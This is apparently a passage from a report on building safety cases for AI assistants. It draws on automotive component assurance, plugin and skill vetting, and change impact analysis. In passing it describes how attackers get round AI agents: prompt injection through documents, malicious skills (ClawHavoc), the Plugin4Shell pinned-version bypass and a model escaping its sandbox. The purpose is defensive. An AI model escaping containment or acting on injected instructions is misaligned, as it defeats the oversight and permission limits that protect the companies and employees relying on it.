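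In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that a safety case should depend as little as possible on the model. They say that nobody understands the internals of a trained model well enough to show that it will always behave as it should, and that testing can't show this either when failures have to be very rare.

Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Koopman in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and the second has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, testers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second, so repairing everything they found would barely improve the second system. Bloomfield and Rushby expect large language models to be like the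 second system.

Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is a guard, a separate component that checks the system's actions as it runs and steps in when one breaks a safety rule. The best guards contain no AI. For example, ordinary navigation software can check whether an AI-controlled drone is inside its permitted airspace, and ordinary guidance software can take over if the drone leaves. They call such systems "assuredly guarded".

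A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard may need AI to detect what is on the road. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Before the crash, the car's software kept switching its classification of the pedestrian between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". A guard that relied on the same classifications could have made the same mistakes.

For the document assistant, C2 and C3 are like the limit on airspace. Software can compare a requested call with a list of permitted ones without understanding any text. Guarding against an answer that misstates a supplier's security status is much harder, because the guard would need the actual status to check the answer against. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example of a guard that can't distinguish a plagiarist's request to rewrite a text from the same request by someone improving their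 English.

They also doubt that safeguards trained into a model can count as independent protection, because such safeguards share the model's errors and its interpretation of the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, say that no one can assure a system built around a language model without some external checking, but concede that the checker will probably also use AI. If it does, the safety case needs evidence that the model and the checker seldom fail on the same inputs.

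A guard lets a safety case assume less about the model, but the case must still assume that the model can't defeat the guard and that it behaves well enough within the actions the guard permits. Anthropic's report of a model that escaped its sandbox shows that the first assumption needs evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 advice to stop trying to align models therefore seems too strong to me. An assistant that can only display text can still mislead the employee who reads it, and better training may be the most practical way to make that less common. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report accepts that both approaches have merit.

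### Reusable templates for AI safety cases

Lee and colleagues offer a quicker way to build a safety argument. From a review of 112 studies, they developed templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and patterns for recurring problems such as systems that keep changing. They propose building a safety case as a network of reusable modules, in which a company substitutes only its own claims and evidence.

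In one example, a document evaluation system has layers for policy, testing, controls and monitoring. The system counts as safe because each layer meets its criteria and the interfaces between layers have been verified. The testing layer requires the system to pass more than 95% of fairness and robustness tests.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of deduction needs stable premises. In an assistant whose tools share a prompt, a new connector can change the success rate even if no one changes the testing layer. Their account of how modules combine also has no equivalent of Kelly's check that the modules' contexts are consistent, so a company that used the templates would have to add one.

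Another example is a new diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the argument for the new tool's safety is based on analogy with the old one. This assumes the model behaves the same way behind a different interface. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that such analogies weaken as systems diverge, and Gringras's experiments showed that a scaffold can change a model's answers just by dropping part of the question. Before reusing the old test results, the company should run a sample of the old tests through the new interface.

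## Assuring a component before its use is known, as automotive suppliers do

The developer of the document assistant's model sells the same model to many other companies and has never seen this company's documents, tools or staff. Makers of car parts have a similar problem. A chip company has to design a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, before it knows whether a customer will put it in a steering system or a gearbox. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has a method for such parts, which it calls Safety Elements out of Context (SEooCs).

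### How a Safety Element out of Context works

Engineers normally start with the vehicle. They list its hazards, set safety goals and work down to requirements for each part. The supplier of an SEooC has no vehicle to start from, so it has to assume what those steps would have produced. Guo (2021), in *Renesas Functional Safety Support for Automotive (3)*, describes the process for software:

1. The supplier writes down its assumptions about what the part will do and which safety requirements it must meet.
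2. It develops the part to those requirements and hands over the assumptions in a safety manual.
3. The customer checks every assumption against the real system. If one doesn't fit, an impact analysis follows, which may lead to a change in the part or in the system's requirements.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, explains that the manual contains two kinds of statement. Assumed safety requirements are what the supplier promises the part will do. Assumptions of use are conditions the customer has to meet, and the promises hold only if the customer meets all those that apply. A customer who can't must add other safety measures or choose another part. ZVEI warns that customers can easily overlook this work.

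Part 10 of the standard describes the method, but only as guidance. If Part 10 conflicts with another part, the other part applies, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Ruiz, Melzi and Kelly (2015) complained in *Systematic Application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* that the first edition lacked a systematic process for such components.

### One microcontroller, from assumption to integration

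NXP's *Safety Manual for MPC5777C* (2017) covers a microcontroller for systems that need safety levels up to ASIL D, the highest in ISO 26262. NXP couldn't know what the chip would control, so it assumed a general job of reading instructions, carrying them out and storing the results correctly. Mechanisms on the chip provide most of the protection for that job. NXP left the safety of inputs and outputs mainly to the customer because they vary widely between applications.

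The manual defines four safe states for the chip: working correctly, signalling an internal error, in reset, and without power. A chip without power gives no wrong commands, but whether the car is safe depends on everything around the chip. The manual therefore has numbered assumptions about the rest of the system, including these:

- SM_015: the system puts itself into a safe state when the chip signals an internal error.
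- SM_017: the system does the same when the chip has no power.
- SM_019: the application treats it as a failure if the chip keeps switching between reset and normal operation.

Other suppliers make similar demands. For one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments assumes that the customer will add an external voltage monitor and a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if the software stops sending it regular signals.

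Suppose a carmaker uses the NXP chip for power steering. A motor helps the driver turn the wheel, but a steel column still connects the wheel to the tyres. If the chip signals an error or loses power, a separate circuit disconnects the motor. The steering becomes heavy but still works. If the engineers can show that this is safe enough, SM_015 and SM_017 hold.

They also have to check the timing. The system must detect a fault, signal it and react before the fault can cause harm. Suppose the limit is 10 milliseconds, detection takes 1 and disconnecting the motor takes 5. In the chip's slow signalling mode, the error signal can take another 8, for a total of 14. In the fast mode it takes at most 0.064, for a total of just over 6, so the chip is suitable for this system only in the fast mode.

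The carmaker then wants to use the design in a car with no steering column, where only electronics connect the steering wheel to the tyres. The chip is the same, but if it loses power the driver can't steer, so SM_017 is false. NXP tells customers in this position to begin a change process with an impact analysis. The engineers might add a second chip that takes over if the first fails.

A customer who replaces an assumed measure with another has to show that the replacement is similarly effective. For example, it should catch the same share of faults and be no more likely to fail from a shared cause. Two steering chips on one power cable would not pass, because a single break would disable both. If the replacement is less effective, the customer has to state how much higher the failure rate will be. This rule would be useful for AI systems too, because a company that can't meet an assumption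 would have to record what it lost.

### Track records, raw evidence and partial safety cases

ISO 26262 also allows customers to reuse parts not developed as SEooCs. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues list two ways to do this in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. One is a proven-in-use argument, which relies on a part's record in service instead of its development. Anyone making this argument has to define exactly which part has the record and analyse what has changed since. The document assistant would probably meet neither requirement. Millions of people may have used its model safely, but with other tools and perhaps in an earlier version.

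The other route is to evaluate a part that already exists. STMicroelectronics did this with an off-the-shelf family of microcontrollers, and its *STM8AF Series safety manual* (2020) still follows the layout of an SEooC manual. The manual lists eight assumptions, including that the final product will last no more than ten years and that the chip will not run software unrelated to safety alongside its safety functions. This is encouraging for AI because it means a developer could write useful assumptions for a model that already exists.

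Some suppliers provide only "certification packs", which Kelly describes as raw evidence, usually sold for an extra fee, from which the customer must build an argument. He compares this to giving a house buyer a pile of building materials. He proposes that suppliers instead provide a partial safety case, with arguments and evidence for the claims they predict customers will need. For an operating system, one claim might be that programs can't interfere with each other's memory. The customer still has to fit the partial case into a safety case for the whole system.

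A European railway standard, in the 1998 version that Kelly discusses, has three levels of safety case, which would suit AI systems well:

| Level | Railway example | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A points machine, which moves the rails to send a train onto another track | The model |
| Generic application | The points machine in a particular type of junction | The model in an assistant that searches internal documents with read-only tools |
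| Specific application | One resignalling scheme | This company's assistant |

The safety case for the resignalling scheme can cite the case for the type of junction, which can cite the case for the machine. Each safety case also has a section showing that the conditions attached to the cases it relies on have been met. A developer could write the middle-level case once for hundreds of similar assistants, and each company would then need to argue only for what is particular to its own assistant.

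### Six assumptions of use for the assistant's model

McDermid and colleagues see the analysis of an SEooC as conceptually similar to the tests that AI developers run on their models, because both examine a component apart from any particular use. But test results alone are closer to Kelly's certification pack, while DeepMind's argument about scheming is closer to a partial safety case because it also includes claims and reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the argument lacked a description of the assumed surroundings.

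For the document assistant, the developer might hand over these assumptions:

| Subject | Assumption of use | How the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can call only search tools that read internal documents | Compare the tool list with the approved one every night |
| Input sources | The developer's injection safeguards inspect every search result before the model acts on it | Put harmless test instructions in the document store and see whether the safeguards catch them |
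| Memory | Nothing the model reads or writes in one session reaches a later one | Give the model a made-up word and search for it in the next session's prompt |
| Permissions | Software outside the model blocks any call that would change a record or send text out of the company | Attempt such calls directly, without the model |
| Monitoring | The company logs every tool call, and somebody investigates each blocked call within a day | Trigger a blocked call and time the response |
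| Human review | A person who can judge the answer reads it before anyone acts on it | Plant wrong answers and count how many people catch |

The assumption about inputs is deliberately weaker than P2. It can still hold when the document store contains a supplier's brochure, and the developer can test how well its safeguards handle brochures.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its guidance on agents contain information relevant to several of these assumptions. The prompt injection results are the most directly useful, because an integrator can see from them why the safeguards should stay on and that they aren't enough. The sandbox escape is a reason to test permissions instead of trusting them, and users' habit of tuning out repeated prompts is a reason to measure human review.

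These findings are about the model and its users, and an integrator has to turn them into conditions. This is hardest for tools, because the integrator can't tell from Anthropic's alignment tests how the model will behave with the integrator's own search function. For memory, the integrator would need results from sessions that began with old notes.

Suppose the company lets the assistant prepare supplier reports overnight and send them directly to the purchasing system. The company has approved that transfer, but nobody reads the reports first, so the assumption about human review is false. Under NXP's rule, the company could replace the human reader with an automated reviewer that catches as many wrong answers. It would also have to show that the reviewer doesn't share the model's limitations. McDermid and colleagues warn that two different models trained on the same data are likely to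 have similar limitations. If employees caught 80% of the planted errors and the reviewer catches 70%, the share that gets through rises from 20% to 30%, and the company should record that increase in the safety case.

### Uses too varied to list

A supplier can state assumptions only about uses it has thought of. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric cars, which a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to each front wheel and the rear axle, to the rear axle alone, or to each rear wheel. Analysing all of these was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more uses than a motor.

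The best reply is to declare a narrower use, as the railway standard does at its middle level. The developer's assurance would cover only assistants that read internal documents and can't take actions. A company that added an email connector would know immediately that it had gone outside the declared use.

Even a narrow use includes many configurations. Guo describes two ways to verify configurable software. The supplier or the customer can verify the exact configuration in the product, or the supplier can verify a range and let customers show that theirs falls inside it. Testers don't have to try every combination in the range. For ten settings that can each be on or off, six well-chosen configurations cover every combination of any two settings, and twelve cover every combination of any three. Testing pairs would not be enough for an AI assistant, since the theft of a confidential document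 needed three capabilities at once. Testing combinations of settings also doesn't cover everything employees might ask.

The developer could also separate conditions that every customer must meet from those a customer must meet only to rely on a particular promise. Šljivo and colleagues call these strong and weak conditions. Keeping the injection safeguards on might be a strong condition, while having no memory between sessions might be a weak one that applies only to customers who rely on single-session test results. The researchers demonstrated the idea on software that positions the lifting arm of two related construction machines, so it is unclear how well it would work for a product as varied as a language model.

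A declared use also needs something to keep the system within it. Car suppliers face this problem because an SEooC often contains functions that a particular customer doesn't need. ZVEI suggests removing the unused code or checking that the application never calls it. STMicroelectronics tells customers to disable unused parts of the chip at start-up and to keep checking the settings that prevent interference.

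The company can treat unused tools the same way, but it can't remove the model's unused abilities. A model approved only for searching documents can still write malicious code if an employee asks. Blocking tools would stop the assistant from running that code but not from showing it to the employee. The narrower use therefore supports strong claims about what the assistant can do through its tools, but weaker claims about what it might write.

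### Behaviour without a specification

NXP can say that its chip operates correctly when it meets its specification. A language model's answers have no such specification, so a developer can't promise correct operation in the same sense.

McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream work on the model should give downstream engineers general classes of failure to interpret for their own system. One class is distributional shift, when the model operates in conditions unlike those it was trained on. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, for example, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are large enough to detect at the same distance.

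Engineers already have a method for this sort of analysis, the hazard and operability study, in which they ask what would happen if something in a system were missing, unwanted, excessive or wrong. For the document assistant, "missing" might mean an answer that leaves out the latest security check on a supplier, and "wrong" might mean a price from last year's plan. The developer could report how often its model omits relevant passages, and the company could decide which omissions would be dangerous.

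McDermid and colleagues call their classes speculative and say that research is needed to link them to particular systems. Safety engineers may also require fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, while attempts to bypass a model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of percent of test cases. Whether the higher rate is acceptable depends on what a failure can do in the system, so the company needs to analyse this before the model's test results can support a safety claim.

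### Closed models that change

Most companies can't inspect the model they buy. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) write for engineers who build closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems, such as clinical assistants. They point out that the development of these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which assume a particular context. They build on the BIG argument, which has separate parts for the model and the system. This separation at least shows which claims an integrator has to take from the developer.

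Secrecy alone isn't a decisive objection, because chip buyers don't see everything either. STMicroelectronics keeps its full safety case confidential and opens it only to authorised bodies for audit and inspection, and AI developers could do the same. But an auditor can trace a chip's failure through its design, while McDermid and colleagues consider full visibility and understanding unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models. An auditor of an AI model could usefully confirm that the developer ran its tests properly and reported the bad results, but could not confirm from the weights that the model will behave as intended.

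When a developer updates a hosted model, the component itself changes, whereas the chips already in cars stay the same when NXP revises a manual. The company could make the model version another assumption of use and treat any update as a failed assumption. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends more broadly that a safety case record how the system can change during the period its claim covers.

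This works only if the company learns about the update. The company could ask the developer for a fixed version with a known end date, and run the same small set of requests every night in case something changes anyway. These requests would catch a large shift in behaviour but could easily miss a small one.

STMicroelectronics forbids customers from running safety functions while they erase and reprogram the chip's flash memory. A company using an AI model could likewise take it offline when the version changes and let employees use the ordinary document search until the new version has passed its tests.

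## Vetting third-party plugins, connectors and custom agents

Outside companies can change the document assistant's integrations as well as its hosted model. The supplier of a calendar connector can rewrite it at any time, and employees may want plugins from suppliers that nobody at the company has heard of. Vetting means checking an integration before adding it to the configuration and again while people use it.

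For the calendar connector, the company would want answers to five questions:

- Who made it? A platform can verify the supplier's identity and ask for proof that the supplier controls the server's web address.
- What does its code do? Somebody has to read the code or watch it run, and many suppliers keep it on their own computers.
- What does it ask for? The login permissions show whether the connector can edit events or only read them.
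- How does the model behave with it? Only tests of the model and the connector together can show this.
- Will it stay the same? No inspection on a single day can settle that.

A good answer to one question doesn't help much with the others, because even a famous software company can write a connector that requests far too much access, and an anonymous hobbyist can write a safe one.

How much a reviewer can find out also depends on the kind of integration:

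| Integration | What it is | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular task | All of it, unless it tells the agent to load more from elsewhere |
| Remote tool server | A program on the supplier's computers, which the agent calls over the internet | The tool definitions and the results of trial calls, but usually not the code |
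| Plugin | A package that can contain skills and the settings for connecting to tool servers | The package, but not the code on any remote server |
| Custom agent | Instructions and a selection of tools that a user has put together | All of it, if the reviewer knows it exists |

Installing one plugin can add several components. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published a common format in August 2026 for packaging skills and server settings together. An employee who installs a plugin for its spreadsheet skill may also connect the assistant to a server.

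### What the platforms check

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of integrations and publish rules for it. ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, has been much more open.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires suppliers to verify their identity as a person or business and to prove they control the server's domain. Software then scans the package and the server's tools. For a plugin that connects to a server, the supplier also gives the review team a test account, a video, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should not.

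The supplier writes these eight requests, so they are better evidence that a plugin works than that it is safe. If a plugin mishandled one request in 20 at random, it would still pass all eight about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The supplier also can't know which other connectors a customer will use.

The review is more useful for checking tool labels, which a server can set falsely. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists labels that don't match a tool's behaviour as a common reason for rejection. For example, a tool that sends email can't be labelled read-only. A label in the directory is therefore better evidence than one from an unknown server, at least on the day of the review.

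Anthropic's directory contains "verified" and "community" connectors. In July 2026, Anthropic said that verified connectors had been reviewed for security, reliability and compatibility, and that community connectors had passed only automated checks. Both work the same way once a user connects them. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit", but an employee may never see that warning, because Claude can recommend any connector in the directory during a chat.

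*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026 anyone with a skill file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. ClawHub has since introduced scans that combine an antivirus service with a language model that examines the code, according to *SkillProbe* (2026).

| Platform | Who checks a new listing | Later checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software, then a review team | Daily scans of a server's tools, and a new review when a skill changes | OpenAI keeps the tool definitions but no copy of the server's code |
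| Anthropic | Software, and also Anthropic's reviewers for verified connectors | Ongoing reviews | Verification is not a security audit |
| ClawHub, early 2026 | Nobody before publication | Software scans each skill after publication | Publishers did not have to prove who they were |

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to remove a listing at any time and for any reason. This protects users from a plugin that turns out to be harmful, but a company could suddenly lose a connector it depends on.

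The Chinese company DeepSeek is planning an official plugin store for DeepSeek Harness, its open-source agent software, which has grown without one. Chang (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands*, reports that Harness had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November, more than four times as many as three months earlier. There were about 35,000 third-party plugins, and roughly 60% of active users had made or installed at least one, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026).

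Users currently get DeepSeek Harness plugins from several third-party markets. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽 负责人承诺升级* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes developers' complaints that a Harness update can break a plugin or even stop Harness from starting. DeepSeek has promised to improve compatibility and security. An official store could test plugins against each new version before users get it, which no third-party market can do as well. DeepSeek would have to decide how much to check and who would do it.

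### What can change after approval

Employees may use an integration for years after a directory approves it. OpenAI's rules cover changes made after approval in unusual detail. When a supplier rewords a tool's description or changes its input format, the old definition stays in use until the new one passes automated checks. A new tool is unavailable until it passes, and a deleted tool disappears at the next scan. If a check doesn't finish, OpenAI does not count the change as approved.

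These rules cover what the model reads about a tool, but not everything the tool does. Calls go to the supplier's live server, and OpenAI acknowledges that changes to the server take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. A supplier can also change what a tool returns without a new scan or submission, as long as the change fits the published definition.

For example, if the calendar connector's published definition specifies only that it returns text, its supplier could start including event notes without any change to the directory entry. That would make claim C1 false. The company could protect C1 without relying on the supplier by having its scaffold keep only the titles, times and names from each result.

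Local plugins can change too. aah-stack's *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, a copy of Anthropic's directory on GitHub, includes a warning that Anthropic cannot verify that plugins will work as intended or "that they won't change".

The person in control of a plugin may also change. The security company AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of the online repositories that held their code, affecting 134,000 agents. Checking the original authors' identities would not have helped, because those authors were honest.

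### Plugin4Shell

The usual protection against such a swap is version pinning. A reviewer examines one version of a plugin, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies an exact snapshot of the files. From then on, agents should install only that snapshot.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, disclosed that this protection had failed in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version but did not check which version it had received. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while it still reported the pinned version. The attack did not require the user to click anything or the marketplace to be dishonest.

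The repair is simple. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line of code, which compares the files that arrived with the pin and stops the installation if they differ. But the vendors responded differently:

| Agent | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in June, in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix in August |
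| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the source of these dates, points out that Anthropic's release notes did not mention the fix. A company that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent could have delayed this one. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as safe from later changes to the repository.

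AIR sells its own vetted marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But OpenAI's public changelog for Codex also supports the central finding, because it lists a new check on pinned plugins.

A flaw like this can make a safety case wrong even when all the records are consistent. The company approves, tests and records version A, while the assistant runs version B. As with the supposedly offline tests that Anthropic's partner ran, the records describe the intended configuration rather than the actual one.

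The company should therefore record what employees' computers are actually running. It can compute a hash of the installed files every night and compare it with the hash of the files it tested. This check should be independent of the agent's own report. The method doesn't work for a remote server, because the company never receives the server's files. The company can at best repeat a fixed set of requests, as with a hosted model, but a malicious supplier could answer those correctly while treating other requests differently.

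### How many skills are harmful

Skills are easier to study than remote servers because anyone can download a skill. The first large study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. Two more appeared in February, Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour. *Context Matters* (2026) compares how many skills three marketplaces report as suspicious.

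| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical security issue | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious content | 76 cases (1.9%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 skills (0.16%) |
| *Context Matters* | ClawHub | Reported as suspicious | 46.8% |
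| *Context Matters* | Skills.sh | Reported as suspicious | 23% |
| *Context Matters* | SkillsDirectory | Reported as suspicious | 6% |

Much of the range comes from differences in what the studies counted. A skill with a password left in its script is vulnerable, but its author may have meant no harm. In the first study, skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have a vulnerability as those without.

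The figures for confirmed malicious skills are minimums because researchers may have missed some. The first study also left out 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those it initially found, because their repositories were gone. The study warns that marketplaces and users probably remove malicious skills more often than others, so the remaining skills may look safer than the full set was.

Scanners flagged 46.8% of ClawHub's skills as suspicious, so most of the warnings are probably false alarms if the aim is to find malicious skills. If 1.9% of the skills were malicious, as in Snyk's sample, and the scanners caught every one, only about 4% of the flagged skills would be malicious. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but even if the malicious share were five times as high, about 80% of the warnings would be wrong. A company that blocked every suspicious skill would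 lose nearly half the marketplace, but if staff could override the warnings, they would soon learn to ignore them.

Scanners also miss some malicious skills. At least eight skills that Snyk's researchers had confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its report. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), based on three live marketplaces, concludes that artificial test sets make detection look easier than it is. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User*, more sophisticated attackers do more to avoid detection. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against crude attacks but much weaker evidence against skilled ones.

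A company also needs to know about the skills its employees are likely to install, which may differ from the average listing. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) addresses this by sampling 6,309 listings from the middle of the popularity range, leaving out skills that nobody uses and the most popular ones, which already get a lot of scrutiny. One publisher contributed 266 of these listings, while the median publisher contributed one, so a single publisher's habits can noticeably shift percentages calculated from the sample.

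### A few accounts behind many malicious skills

In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub and found a coordinated campaign now known as ClawHavoc. By 5 February, researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers gave them names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings.

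This one campaign included over seven times as many malicious skills as a larger study, in which researchers confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills. The risk therefore depends greatly on the marketplace and the month. A single actor was also behind 54.1% of the malicious activity in the larger study.

Checking publishers may therefore be more efficient than checking skills one by one. Banning 12 accounts removes 1,184 skills, although without identity checks the attackers can open new accounts and wait a week. OpenAI requires a verified identity, which makes this harder. Identity checks don't help when somebody takes over an honest publisher's repository, so a directory also needs a way to detect changes.

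Popularity is poor evidence of safety. ClawHavoc involved false ratings, and AIR reports that a malicious skill its researchers built as a demonstration spread widely and gave them control of more than 26,000 agents.

Marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. But copies may remain on the computers of people who had already installed the skills, so a company needs its own list of what employees have installed and someone to check it against these reports.

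### Safeguards after the first review

Version pinning blocks unreviewed changes, but also security fixes. If a quarter of skills contain a vulnerability, a company that pins its skills and never updates them will keep some of those vulnerabilities indefinitely. Each pin needs an owner who watches for security updates and tests them.

A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a set of files since the holder of a secret key signed them. How much protection this gives depends on who signs. If the plugin's author signs, a malicious author, or a thief with the author's key, can sign harmful code. If the marketplace signs the version it reviewed, somebody who controls only the plugin's repository can't produce a valid signature for a different version. Marketplace signing would have been a good defence against Plugin4Shell if the agents had checked the signature, but the original mistake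 was itself a missing check.

Permission limits are the most valuable safeguard because they can work regardless of what the integration's code does. Plugins for coding agents usually have the same access as the employee who runs them, as AIR points out, so a malicious plugin can reach confidential files without bypassing any access controls. Under claim C3, a calendar connector whose supplier turned malicious could return false events but could not delete real ones.

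The company still has to test the limits, because a reviewer who only looks at the settings menu may record a protection that does not exist. In September 2026, 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板*, another Chinese news report, reported that the strictest security setting in DeepSeek Harness had no effect. An installed plugin could read the user's API key, a secret code that gives software access to a paid service.

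Having a person re-approve every change is harder to sustain. If the company has ten integrations and each changes once a week, someone has to review 520 changes a year, and approval fatigue is likely. Software could approve a change when the permissions, owner, tool descriptions and data destinations stay the same and a set of standard tests still passes. A person would review the rest. Similarly, OpenAI requires a server that moves to a different host to go through the whole submission process again as a new plugin.

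### Custom agents and plugins made on request

Integrations built for private use don't go through public review. OpenAI asks developers to submit only plugins they intend for the public, and lets them connect their own servers for private or workspace use without submitting anything. Only the company using the integration can then review it.

The number of such integrations is likely to grow because people no longer need to program to make them. TechNode's *DeepSeek showcases Creator Mode for building custom plugins through conversation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek demonstrated a Creator Mode that builds a plugin from a plain-language request. An employee in purchasing could ask for a plugin that drafts reminders about late deliveries, and could judge whether the reminders read well, but may not know which records the plugin reads or where it saves copies. Knowing who made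 the plugin is also less informative than usual, because an honest employee requested it but a model wrote the code.

A custom agent may be dangerous because of the tools it combines. An employee who works with both purchasing and support might give one agent access to document search, supplier emails and forum posts, recreating the unsafe set even though each tool passed review.

The company doesn't need to review every possible agent. If one closure calculation shows that all the approved tools are safe together, employees can choose freely from them. In this case the tools aren't all safe together, so the software for building agents has to block the unsafe combination. The company would still need to test how the model behaves under an employee's instructions, at least for agents that many people use or that can take actions.

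Custom agents also keep running after the people who made them stop attending to them. A named owner and an expiry date would help, so that an agent stops working when its owner leaves the company unless someone else reviews it and takes it over.

### Central review or open distribution

Unlike a single company, a central directory can verify thousands of suppliers, compare their plugins to spot a campaign such as ClawHavoc, and withdraw a harmful listing for everybody. One good review also saves many customers from repeating the work, and most small companies would never do it themselves.

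However, a central reviewer knows nothing about a particular company's documents, staff or other connectors. People may also trust an approved listing more than the platform operator intends. Strict rules can keep some plugins out of the directory, so the riskier ones may go unreviewed. For example, OpenAI doesn't accept plugins with lifecycle hooks, which run code automatically at set points in the agent's work, and suggests that users install them by hand.

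Open distribution gives users more choice and lets anyone inspect a skill before installing it. DeepSeek's 35,000 plugins suggest strong demand for this. But few users can judge code, and in ClawHavoc the ratings they might have relied on were false. User control works best when the user is an organisation with someone whose job is to check what it installs.

Some platforms now let administrators decide what employees can install. In November 2026, GitHub added a setting that makes plugins the only way to add skills, custom agents, tool servers and hooks to Copilot (KBY Technologies, *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*). This gives a company one channel to monitor instead of five or six, but it doesn't make the plugins safe. A company that also relies on pinned versions should first confirm that Copilot now checks them.

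A company with a safety case seems best off keeping its own short list of approved connectors in addition to using a central directory. The directory's review can support claims about who made the calendar connector and what its tools are supposed to do. The company would still have to enforce read-only access itself, test the assistant with hostile event titles, and notice when the connector starts returning something new.

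## Working out how much of the argument to redo after a change

When a connector starts returning something new, or the company wants to add a tool, someone has to decide which parts of the safety case to redo. In change impact analysis, engineers decide this by following the links in the argument from whatever changed to the claims that depend on it.

### How change impact analysis works

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe five steps for arguments drawn in GSN:

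1. Recognise that something has happened that could challenge the safety case.
2. Mark the requirements, evidence and context that it touches directly.
3. Follow the links to every claim it could affect, and decide whether each one still holds.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Repair the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

A challenge to a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims it supports, while a challenge to an assumption also spreads downwards to everything below the point where the author attached it. These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They produce a list of claims that might have failed, and an engineer then has to examine each one. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason whenever an engineer decides that a claim is unaffected, because a mistake there can hide other claims that the change affects.

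In their example, a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second figure is no longer supported, but the 5-second claim still is, because the tests support it separately. The engineers rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they change the worst-case figure and leave the claims that rest on it as they were.

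### Tracing the web-page reader

Suppose the company wants to add the web-page reader to its original document assistant, which has only a search tool. This change would directly affect three elements of the safety case: the assumption that employees wrote everything the assistant reads (P2), the list of tools under P3, and the test report under P1.

If the company attached P2 to the strategy near the top of the diagram, the rules flag everything below it, as well as the overall claim and the other assumption, P5. An engineer then examines all five premises:

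- P1, that the model behaved safely in tests of this configuration, has lost its support, because the test report describes the old configuration.
- P2 is false because outsiders write web pages.
- P3 is false because the reader sends addresses out and can trigger actions on some sites.
- P4, that sessions start without memory, holds if the reader keeps no cookies or saved pages. The engineer checks this and records the result.
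- P5 is still true but protects less, because page requests go out before anyone reads the answer.

To repair the argument, the company can follow Kelly and McDermid and consider weakening the claim, narrowing its context or finding new evidence. It doesn't want to weaken its claim about leaks, so it uses software outside the model to restrict the reader to addresses that an employee has typed and to block its access to the company's own business systems. This restores most of P3.

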